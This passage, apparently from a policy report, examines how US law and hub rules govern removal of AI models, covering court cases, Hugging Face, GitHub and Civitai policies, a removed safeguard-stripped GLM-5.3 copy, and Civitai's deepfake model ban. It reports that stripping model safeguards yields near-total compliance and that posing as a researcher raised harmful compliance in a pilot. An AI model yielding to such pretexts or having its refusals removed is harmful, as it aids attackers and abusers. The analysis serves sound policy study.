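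The right to choose which models to host belongs to the hub, so it doesn't help an uploader if the hub would rather comply with government pressure. *Moody* may even make the uploader's position worse, because a court order forcing the hub to restore a model could violate that right.

### Foreign developers and American downloaders

Alibaba and DeepSeek could not bring these claims from China, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who want to use those companies' models may have a better case. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Court ruled for an American whose copy of the Peking Review, a Chinese magazine, had been held by the post office under a law that required him to request its delivery.

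In the 1960s the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Corliss Lamont, to whom an issue of the *Peking Review* was addressed, sued instead of returning the card. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck the rule down because it burdened the addressee's own First Amendment rights, even though the magazine came from a foreign government and Lamont could have received his copy just by returning the postcard.

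If officials pressed Hugging Face to gate Chinese models, so that Americans had to identify themselves and ask for access, a user could argue that the request form is a close equivalent of Lamont's postcard. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the *Peking Review* was undoubtedly speech and model weights may not be. Americans who have built their own models on Qwen would have a further argument, since they are publishing their own work.

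*TikTok v. Garland* (2025), by contrast, favors the government. Congress had passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok, and barred American app stores and hosting services from carrying it if ByteDance refused. TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, argued that the law violated their free speech rights and its own. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and found that preventing China from collecting data on so many Americans was a good enough reason for the law.

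TikTok v. Garland shows that the US government can cut off a foreign product by regulating the companies that distribute it, even when Americans use the product to speak. But its reasoning doesn't easily apply to model weights. TikTok sent its users' data to a company that the Chinese government could influence, whereas a downloaded model can run on a computer with no internet connection and send nothing to its developer. The US government would need a different reason to restrict weights, such as the risk that a model writes code with hidden flaws. The justices also stressed that their ruling was narrow, and they were reviewing a statute that Congress had debated and passed. An official who achieved the same result through informal pressure could not claim the same deference. Trade and sanctions powers might give the government another formal way to restrict weights, with its own legal limits.

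### Recent rulings on AI, and what remains undecided

The closest rulings so far concern what models produce or what developers must disclose. The mother of a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot sued its maker, Character Technologies, which asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge refused in May 2025, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Barthold thinks this contradicts both law and logic. The ruling was preliminary, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

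In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to OpenAI threatening an investigation because ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* notes that Missouri was the lead plaintiff in *Murthy*. FIRE warns that if courts decide AI output is not speech, officials could dictate answers instead of pressing for them.

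In 2026 a federal court refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish information about their training data. The court treated the required disclosures as commercial speech, which gets weaker protection, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The AI company xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues for upholding the law. Because the appeal concerns disclosure, it could easily end without the court addressing whether anyone has a right to publish weights.

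No court has decided any of the following:

- whether publishing model weights is speech
- whether someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result is expressing anything
- whether a hub's selection of models is an editorial choice under *Moody*
- whether *Lamont* gives Americans a right to download foreign weights
- how a court should judge a threat aimed at what a model can do and not at any message

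It is also unclear who could bring these questions before a judge. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asks who outside the AI companies would have standing to sue. He thinks frontier AI deserves protection, but that its defenders need more than the argument that "code is speech".

A model hub might be the first to ask a court whether model weights are protected speech, by challenging a new California law. From January 1, 2027, the law will forbid sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly carrying a generative AI system that lacks certain required disclosures, according to The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*.

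## What model hubs prohibit and how they enforce it

Courts have not decided whether publishing model weights is speech, so in practice a hub's own rules determine whether a model stays up. Those rules also matter in lawsuits over government pressure. The social media users in *Murthy* lost largely because the platforms' own policies could explain the removals, and a hub's rules can be broad enough to explain almost any removal.

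### What the rules forbid

A hub can ban a model based on what its maker intends or what the model can do. The choice matters because most models have many uses. The same model file can help a company find and fix security holes in its software or help an attacker exploit them.

Hugging Face's content policy restricts content mostly by its purpose. The current version is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by late October 2026. The policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". That wording fits a virus better than a model, which generates nothing until a user prompts it. Many good coding models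 will write malware if the user words the request cleverly, so a literal reading would cover many ordinary models, but Hugging Face evidently doesn't read the policy that way.

ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists the policy's more familiar bans: harassment, hate speech, terrorist content, sexual content made without explicit consent, any sexual content involving minors, and breaches of privacy or copyright. Uploaders must also take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use their files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face added this duty in 2025 under pressure from Australia's online safety regulator.

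GitHub also judges content by its purpose but explains in more detail how it does so. It forbids content that directly supports an unlawful attack already under way, unless the content had a legitimate use before the abuse began. It expressly allows research into malware and software flaws because it thinks publication helps defenders. If criminals abuse such a project very widely, GitHub may restrict it, usually by making people log in to see it. GitHub fully removes a project only as a last resort and tries to keep restrictions temporary.

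GitHub has a separate rule for AI tools, which bans projects that encourage or even suggest using AI to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or nonconsensual intimate imagery. To apply it, GitHub examines how a project's makers configure and market it, what the documentation contains, which sites the project links to and what help the makers give users. A general-purpose image generator that would otherwise pass might break the rule if it linked to a deepfake pornography site. GitHub took public comments on the rule for 30 days. It also asked the maintainers of one affected project to make a few changes, such as removing links to such sites, and said it hoped they would keep the project public.

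Civitai's strictest rule bans every model or image of a real person, "regardless of context or rating" (*Policy Update*, 2025). The site adopted it in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. It had already banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Because the rule on real people depends only on what a model depicts, moderators can apply it without guessing at anyone's motives, but it also covers non-sexual models, such as an adapter for drawing a prime minister in ordinary clothes.

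| | Hugging Face | GitHub | Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules most relevant to dangerous models | No content designed to damage or break into systems, or that attempts to generate malicious code | No direct support for an active attack; no AI projects that promote making certain abusive or extremist material | No real people; no incest, self-harm or certain fetishes |
| What a moderator must judge | Mainly purpose | Purpose, from the project's marketing, documents and links | What the file depicts |
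| Room beyond the listed bans | An express clause allowing it | A broad ban on activity that "significantly harms other users" | Frequent changes to the rules |
| Steps short of removal | Asking for changes, lowering the ranking, adding an adult-content tag | Asking for changes, requiring a login | Hiding content, stopping its makers from earning money |

ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, has less choice about what it hosts because Chinese law sets many of the rules. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators that find prohibited information to stop its transmission, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Rules that took effect in 2023 also forbid generative AI services from producing content that incites subversion of state power. A Chinese official who contacts ModelScope about a model can usually cite a law broad enough to cover the request, so the difference between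 a request and an order matters much less there than in the United States.

Hugging Face's most open-ended provision follows the list of banned categories in its content policy. It allows the company to "moderate other types of Content in response to evolving challenges" from advances in machine learning, according to ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*. The company promises to treat consent as a core value when it does so.

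The clause is sensible because nobody could have written a complete list of dangerous uses in 2023, when Hugging Face announced the policy. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* points out that the potential for harmful output grows as models learn to produce more kinds of content. But under the clause, an uploader can follow every listed rule and still lose a file. Consent doesn't limit the company much either, because although it is a useful guide for judging a model that imitates a singer, it is little help with one that writes ransomware.

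### Reports, sanctions and appeals

Any user can report a repository on Hugging Face through a menu on its page, by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writing a description. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the report then opens a public discussion, so an official who used this menu would leave a record that anyone, including the uploader, could read. But the company also takes complaints by email, which don't appear on the page. A spokesperson gave journalists an address for them in 2025, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

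ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes a non-exhaustive list of sanctions Hugging Face can impose after reviewing a report: asking the uploader for changes, "unranking" the file, marking it as not for all audiences, removing or disabling it, restricting interactions, and suspending or closing the account. An uploader whose model falls in the rankings may attribute the drop to competition, since dozens of newer models appear every hour.

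An uploader who disagrees with a moderation decision can email arguments and evidence to Hugging Face's legal department. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also lets users in the European Union take the decision to a certified outside body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that they can do this if the platform's own complaint system doesn't satisfy them. Hugging Face promises to take part "in good faith", according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*. But the outside body cannot bind the company, so an uploader who wins may still need to go to court.

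Uploaders elsewhere depend largely on Hugging Face's goodwill. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove any file it has concerns about, at any time and "at our sole discretion". It may also suspend an account with or without cause or notice. For disputes over free services, the terms cap the company's liability at $50, except in cases of fraud, gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* shows that these terms still applied in October 2026.

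Hugging Face described its approach more gently in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), where it said it would help users and uploaders resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". It may well do so most of the time. Lawyers draft terms of service for the worst case, and GitHub also keeps "full discretion" over how it punishes a violation. But a promise in a blog post is much harder to enforce than a contract, and Hugging Face's terms give uploaders almost no protection.

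GitHub gives uploaders a better appeals process. They have six months to challenge a decision, and a person must decide the appeal. If the employee who made the original decision reviews the appeal and is inclined to uphold that decision, a different employee reviews it independently. GitHub answers every legitimate appeal and publishes figures on them.

GitHub also has a procedure for government takedown requests, which must come from a relevant official agency, identify illegal content and name the law or court order that makes it illegal. GitHub then tells the affected user that it received a legal takedown request, lets the user appeal, limits the removal to certain countries where possible and posts the request in a public repository. The procedure did not protect the developers of Tornado Cash, because as far as anyone knows the Treasury never sent GitHub a request.

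### Section 230 and a hub's legal exposure

US law gives hubs a great deal of freedom in applying these rules. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a criminal used a model from Hugging Face to write ransomware, the victim would probably lose a suit that blamed the company for publishing the model. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection applies even if the victim has told the website about the harmful material.

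Section 230 also protects a website that removes material it considers "objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. This second protection applies only if the website acts "voluntarily" and in good faith. An uploader could argue that a hub which gave in to a threat did not act voluntarily. That is a good reading of the text, but the argument may fail because courts often apply the first protection to removals too, and the first protection doesn't require the website to act voluntarily or in good faith. In *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015), a Sikh rights group sued Facebook for blocking its page in India, perhaps at the Indian government's request. A federal judge in California dismissed the claim under the first protection, and the Ninth Circuit agreed.

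How Section 230 applies to model hubs is largely untested in court. A hub's claim to protection is strongest when it stores a file that somebody else made and lets people download it. The claim is weaker for a Space, which may produce new text or images on Hugging Face's own computers, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped create. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated material might fall outside Section 230 for this reason.

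Rankings may be another weak point. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it from a claim over a dangerous video it had recommended to a child. A hub that defended its trending list as expression under *Moody* could lose its immunity for that list.

Section 230 also has exceptions for federal criminal charges and intellectual property claims. Copyright complaints follow a separate law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which explains why Hugging Face treats them much more formally. An uploader accused of copyright infringement has a clearer procedure than one accused of distributing a cyberweapon. According to ConductAtlas, if the uploader files a valid objection, the company tells the person who complained, who then has 14 business days to take legal action.

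In most cases, a hub can refuse an official's request with little fear that victims will sue, and can comply with little fear that the uploader will. Section 230 leaves the decision to the company, as its drafters intended. But if an official has other leverage over the company, such as a contract or a pending approval, the legal risk of complying is unlikely to outweigh it.

### The removal of an altered GLM-5.3

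In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a copy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The uploader had removed the copy's safeguards and advertised it for offensive cyber operations. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that many similar files were still available five weeks later.

GLM-5.3's capabilities explain some of the concern. In September Anthropic reported that the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. People with up-to-date browsers may well be safe from these attacks, but many people don't update theirs. In separate tests, a version of the model without its safeguards complied with every harmful request.

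Hugging Face's rules can explain part of what it did. The removed file's advertising showed that its maker intended it for attacks, which fits the ban on content "designed to" break into systems. The same uploader kept a second altered GLM-5.3 on the site and claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The uploader described that copy as having no safeguards but didn't advertise it for attacks, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face could treat the two differently under a test based on purpose, but that test would reward an uploader for describing much the same model more blandly.

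The purpose test doesn't explain why Hugging Face left other models up. Other uploaders openly offered models for offensive security work, including altered versions of a recent DeepSeek model. One described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one such model and not the others, but the company did not respond.

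The simplest explanation is that somebody reported only one of the files. Hugging Face seems to act mostly on reports it receives. When journalists sent it a list of sexual deepfake models in July 2025, it removed only some of them. Hugging Face may also have had a reason it preferred not to give.

Counts of models with safeguards removed depend on which labels are included. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. By July, more than 6,500 models on the site, or roughly one in 450, were tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", the last after a popular tool for removing safeguards. Neither figure is a count of dangerous models, because uploaders choose the tags themselves, some altered models carry none, and many tagged models are too weak to help a criminal much. Still, a moderation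 team that deals with complaints one at a time would struggle to keep up with a tenfold rise in about two years.

### Whether a hub should host them

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes the best case for removing such models. He accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering finished models to everybody. Even if removal didn't stop experts, it would make it somewhat harder for a casual troublemaker to get a working tool.

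Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of these models don't outweigh the risks, especially since uploaders lose control of a model once they release it, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, reports a pilot that put harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Compliance rose from 17% when the user announced a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The models without safeguards were clearly worse, but many people could get help from an ordinary model by falsely claiming to be researchers. The pilot allowed only one question at a time, and more persistent users would probably have got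 more help.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool Heretic, defends altered models. He calls the safeguards censorship and says removing them simply "turns a model into an answering machine". He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He may be right, but a download count can't confirm it because it doesn't show what people do with the file.

Unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, as Woodward himself concedes. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this didn't work, according to *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). The analysis meant submitting large volumes of real attack material, which closely resembles what safeguards are designed to refuse. The episode is good evidence that defenders need models they can run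 themselves, but weaker evidence that they need altered models or that a hub has to offer those to anonymous users.

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make this kind of alteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that the developer controls completely and models with almost no limits. *Guardrails Under Test* does not oppose open weights either, and counts them among the most valuable developments in the field. It calls for developers to build refusals so deeply into a model that removing them would ruin it, but notes that no developer has convincingly shown how to do this.

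Until someone does, the most reasonable policy for a hub is probably to gate the most capable altered models and require users to identify themselves. Defenders could still get the files, but casual users would face a real obstacle. Only asking users to tick a box would achieve very little.

### Singing models of Xi Jinping and Joe Biden

In late 2023 Hugging Face removed several models that let users generate audio of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder of the company, who personally took down one model, said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software that the model relied on. The co-founder also said that Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent.

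Both reasons seem to apply equally to singing models of Joe Biden, then the US president. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site was still hosting some. The timing was also suspicious, because only weeks earlier Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its website and called the block "regrettable". If the company hoped to get back into China, it would have had a motive to spare Xi embarrassment.

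Hugging Face may have wanted to please Beijing, or a Chinese official may have asked for the removals. Quite possibly, an ordinary user complained about Xi and nobody complained about Biden. The public evidence fits all three explanations. If a Chinese official did ask, the models' creators would have no First Amendment claim against that official, because the amendment restrains only American governments.

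Because the co-founder gave reasons, anyone could check whether the same reasons applied to Biden and easily see the inconsistency. Hugging Face gave no reason for removing the altered GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't tell which rule it applied or whether it applied the rule fairly.

### How a request can pass as ordinary enforcement

There is no sign that an American official emailed Hugging Face about that GLM-5.3 model. If one had, the official would not have needed to cite a law, because the company's policy already banned content designed for attacks. Even if the model had fitted no listed category, the clause about evolving challenges would have covered it. Hugging Face could have deleted the file and truthfully told the uploader that it broke the content policy. Outsiders would have seen what they saw in October, a missing page with no explanation.

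Inconsistent treatment would normally help an uploader prove outside interference, because if a hub allows thousands of similar models and suddenly deletes one, something must have singled it out. Judge Alonso reasoned similarly in *Rosado v. Bondi*, where Apple and Facebook had changed their minds right after officials contacted them. But the inference works only if the company is usually consistent. Hugging Face removed Xi and kept Biden, and it removed one model advertised for cyberattacks while keeping others, so another inconsistent removal there would be very weak evidence of interference.

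More precise rules would have drawbacks too. If a hub banned only what it could define precisely, uploaders would write their descriptions to stay just outside the definition, and the hub would have to leave up a new kind of dangerous model until it amended its policy. Discretion helps a hub act responsibly, but it can also help an official who wants a model removed quietly.

A hub could keep its discretion over removals and still disclose who asked for them. GitHub comes closest to this. It says on its transparency pages that it publicly posts every government takedown request it processes, but its procedure is written for requests that cite a law. An official could instead report a project for breaking GitHub's own rules, as European police referral units do with other platforms, and would then use the same channel as any other user. Hugging Face also publishes a collection of takedown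 notices it has received, but a phone call suggesting that staff take another look at a model may not count as a notice, so it might never appear there.

When a host restricts a file, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must say, where relevant, whether the host acted on a notice or on its own initiative, but it must identify who sent the notice only if that is strictly necessary. An uploader in the EU might therefore learn that someone had complained without learning that the complaint came from a government, and one in the United States might not learn of the complaint at all.

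## Civitai's ban on models of real people and where the models went

In spring 2025 Civitai, the hub for image and video models, lost its credit card processor and banned every model made to imitate a real person. It deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had already started saving copies, and by July a reporter had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. Much of the pressure on Civitai came from private companies, but an official who got a model removed would face the same problem, since users could upload their copies elsewhere.

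### The models Civitai hosted

Before the ban, Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed models that could make them. An uploader could comply by advertising the model with non-sexual pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on the site tagged "Celebrity", four in five of which were adapters. Users had downloaded the tagged models about 14.9 million times.

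Of the hundred most downloaded models, 97 were of women, one was of a man and two were of mixed groups. Uploaders used the "Celebrity" tag loosely, and one model was of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used Civitai's own "person of interest" flag to count 33,804 adapters of real people, about 15% of all adapters on the site. They used three language models to identify the people depicted and kept an answer only if at least two agreed on the name and country, which produced a list of 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both sexes, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The method can only recognise people with a public record, so the list leaves out private individuals such as classmates and former partners.

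It is hard to say how many of these models were meant for pornography. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had the tag "nude", but the tags probably understate the number meant for pornography because uploaders had good reason not to advertise a use that Civitai's rules discouraged.

Civitai also let users offer payment for work they wanted done. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that most of these requests were for adapters. Adapters made up 86% of requests for deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*. The buyers wanted a tool that could keep making pictures of the same person and that they could share.

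Such a tool is easy to make. Hawkins and colleagues found tutorials that required about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer has. One user had uploaded 975 celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

### Payment companies and the laws Civitai cited

Civitai made its first concession to the payment companies on April 23, 2025, when it banned several kinds of sexual and violent content. It still allowed models of real people, but it stopped creators from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, 404 Media reported.

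This did not satisfy the card processor. About four weeks later, Civitai announced that it would have to stop taking credit cards on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users could no longer use a card to buy memberships or Buzz, the site's currency for generating images. Civitai also announced the ban on models of real people on May 23.

Civitai said in its statement that it faced "an increasingly strict regulatory landscape" and named the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed on May 19 (quoted in 404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). The Act makes it an offence to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It also requires public websites and apps to set up a process for removing such images when someone reports them (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025, *‘Take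 It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*).

The Act covers images, but Civitai banned models, including those that depict real people clothed. As of June 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes, although Britain had passed one, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Some US state laws come closer. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 Arkansas law that lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards.

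Payment companies most likely forced Civitai to act, and the Take It Down Act made the full ban easier to justify. Civitai made its first concessions five days before the House of Representatives passed the Act, and it attributed them to payment companies. By the time it announced the full ban, its processor had already decided to leave, so the ban can't have been meant to keep that processor, but it may have been meant to attract a new one, which Civitai said it expected to find soon. The Act gave Civitai another reason for the ban, because a site that hosts both images and the models that make them will have fewer images to take down if it drops the models. The payment companies may also have been reacting to the coming law.

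Legislation had a clearer effect in Britain. Civitai blocked all users there and blamed the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content.

None of this looks like jawboning, because Congress passed a public statute and a private company chose its customers. No public evidence shows that an official asked the processor to drop Civitai. If an official had threatened the processor to make it do so, the case would resemble Sheriff Dart's campaign against Backpage, and Civitai might have had a claim. The First Amendment does not limit a processor that makes the same demand on its own, as WikiLeaks found when the card companies cut it off.

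Payment companies can also put pressure on the sites that users move to. Many Civitai users moved their models to a rival, Tensor.Art, which restricted depictions of real celebrities in July 2025 and, like Civitai, blamed payment processors. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that Civitai itself turned to cryptocurrency payments.

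### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before it deleted their models. Its users had begun organising an archive on Discord, a chat service, as soon as Civitai indicated in early May that it would have to change its rules. Hundreds of people were still finding and re-uploading models in July, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

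The figure of 5,000 comes from comparing two lists. Wagner and Cetinic, who had collected data on Civitai's models before the ban, gave 404 Media's reporter a spreadsheet of the deleted ones. It listed each model's name, old web address and SHA-256 hash, a string of characters computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. The reporter looked up these details on a website the archivists had built, which showed what each model did and linked to any copies on Hugging Face.

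The count is a minimum because it includes only copies the archivists had listed. It is about a tenth of the 50,000 or more models that Civitai deleted. Other copies may have survived on other sites or people's own computers, and some models may have been too obscure for anyone to save. Hugging Face had hosted far fewer models of real people before the ban. In late 2024 Hawkins and colleagues found 197 there, although they checked only two families of image model and ignored files with very few downloads.

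On Hugging Face, the archivists gave the files generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching the site for an actress's name would not turn up the model of her. Anyone who knew about the archivists' website could still find it in seconds.

It was also unclear whether Hugging Face's rules covered the files. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people in Hugging Face's content policy, and pointed out that some of the models had innocent uses. Two of the re-uploaded models imitated Vladimir Putin, and people might well want to use those to mock him. However, Hawkins and colleagues quoted a clause in the policy against content published without the consent of the people it represents, which would cover nearly all of the models.

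Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media's questions. It removed some of the models that Transformer reported the following week but did not ban the most prolific uploaders, one of whom mentioned the archive project in their profile. When Transformer checked again in June 2026, some or all of the content from most of these accounts was gone, but most of the accounts remained. The site still hosted many similar adapters from other users.

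Hugging Face could have done more with modest effort, because a small group did most of the copying. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) traced links from CivArchive, a site that preserves models removed from Civitai and other hubs, and found 3,820 model files on Hugging Face, uploaded by 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had a missing or empty description, which makes them hard to find by keyword but easy to pick out as a group. Hugging Face could also have checked uploads against the hashes of the deleted models. This would catch unaltered copies, though an uploader can evade the check by changing a single byte.

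### Small files and very large ones

Adapters are among the easiest models to save because their files are small. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can copy a 100-megabyte adapter in 0.8 seconds. The same connection would need about three hours to copy a language model with 2.8 trillion weights stored at four bits each, which takes up 1.4 terabytes.

| | Adapter | Very large language model |
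|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 megabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
| Time to copy at one gigabit per second | 0.8 seconds | About 3 hours 7 minutes |
| Data sent for 1,000 downloads | 100 gigabytes | 1,400 terabytes |
| Hardware | A good gaming computer | At least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each |

At this size, all 50,000 deleted models would take up 5 terabytes, less than four copies of the large language model. One person with a fast connection could download the whole collection overnight.

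A three-hour download is not much of an obstacle either, and a 1.4-terabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive. But large models are harder to distribute and run. Somebody has to pay to send 1,400 terabytes to a thousand people, which is one reason a free host like Hugging Face matters so much for large models. Torrents spread this burden among the downloaders, but they work well only while enough people keep sharing. Few people who download a model this large can run it, because the chips cost far more than a home computer.

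Removing the model from a hub would therefore mostly hinder people who couldn't have used the file anyway. A company or a foreign government with a data centre could get a copy elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, an article prompted by the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, points out that copies of such models exist on several repositories and as torrents, and that a company can run one offline. Most other people use very large models through a cloud service, so an official who wanted to reduce ordinary use would do better to approach the cloud companies.

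### Evidence on what removal achieves

404 Media expected Civitai's ban to significantly hamper the production of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily". Nobody has directly measured how many fewer images people made, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Wang and colleagues collected 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for purposes that at least one major hub bans or restricts, mostly sexual content. They found that 40.76% were copies that one hub had taken from another, and that 11.99% were still available through CivArchive after a ban on their original site. The paper gives the second figure once as a share of all the models and once as a share of those on CivArchive, so it could mean about 2,900 models or about 1,000.

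The copying can be very fast. Of the sampled models that CivArchive added in April 2025, 79% came from Civitai on April 24, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers were choosing a more tolerant site, but so many additions in one day look more like a bulk import by archivists. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These counts are weak evidence of the effect of the ban on models of real people, which came in the last days of May and affected only a small part of the sample.

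MrDeepfakes, a large website for sexual deepfakes, shut down on May 5, 2025, after a service provider dropped it. The House had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other forums and estimated how active their deepfake sections would have been without the closure. They based each estimate on a blend of the forum's other pornographic sections that had previously followed the same trend. On one forum, the deepfake section averaged 737 more posts a week than estimated. A section of 4chan where people mostly ask for deepfakes averaged about 3,300 more.

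This is fairly good evidence that users moved and that the new law didn't deter them. But it doesn't show that total activity stayed the same, because the researchers did not subtract the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed. They also can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the law. The rise on the first forum began in March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for much of late April. Civitai's ban also fell within the period, so these increases happened even as the largest source of deepfake models was being closed off.

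*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), a study of another 4chan community, gives more reason to think that removal helps. It analysed 282,154 posts made between June and November 2025 in threads devoted to sexual deepfakes, and found adapters of 141 female celebrities in circulation, far fewer than Civitai had offered. Mentions of models and other tools rose in July and August, then fell. The researchers think some sharing may have moved to the threads from Civitai, but their data begins after the ban, so they can't compare it with earlier activity. According to one post, a respected maker of adapters shared them only by torrent "because he is American".

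People who could not make deepfakes themselves rarely got them by asking. Of 17,702 requests for an image, only 62 received one in reply. The researchers' software missed some replies, so the true number is probably higher, but most people clearly got nothing. Some learned to make deepfakes themselves. Among 71 named users who went from other activities to posting deepfakes, 40 had previously been in contact with someone who taught or shared tools. Others could use commercial "nudify" apps, which need no adapter or skill and were not affected by Civitai's ban. The researchers found 54 of these apps mentioned on Reddit.

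Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles matter even if determined people get round them, because many of those who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research that found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because people who can't find a pirated film can easily buy it, but a sexual deepfake of a classmate has no legal substitute. Someone who wants one may give up or try harder.

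Civitai's ban probably helped most the people who had not yet been modelled. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded almost 2,400 new celebrity models to the site, which ranked them, let people tip their makers and could run them without a download. An archive of old files does not replace those features or the supply of new models. The ban made existing models harder to find by chance, but it could not recall copies that people already had. Similarly, a US official's request to Hugging Face could not affect a hub in China or a torrent.

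The ban might have worked better without warning. Civitai told its users weeks ahead that changes were coming, and archivists used that time to copy models. Deleting the files first and explaining later would leave fewer copies, but honest uploaders would lose their chance to object or save their own work. An official who wanted a removal to last would have the same reason to request it quietly and without notice.

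## Sexual deepfake tools on Hugging Face: an Australian regulator and a US senator

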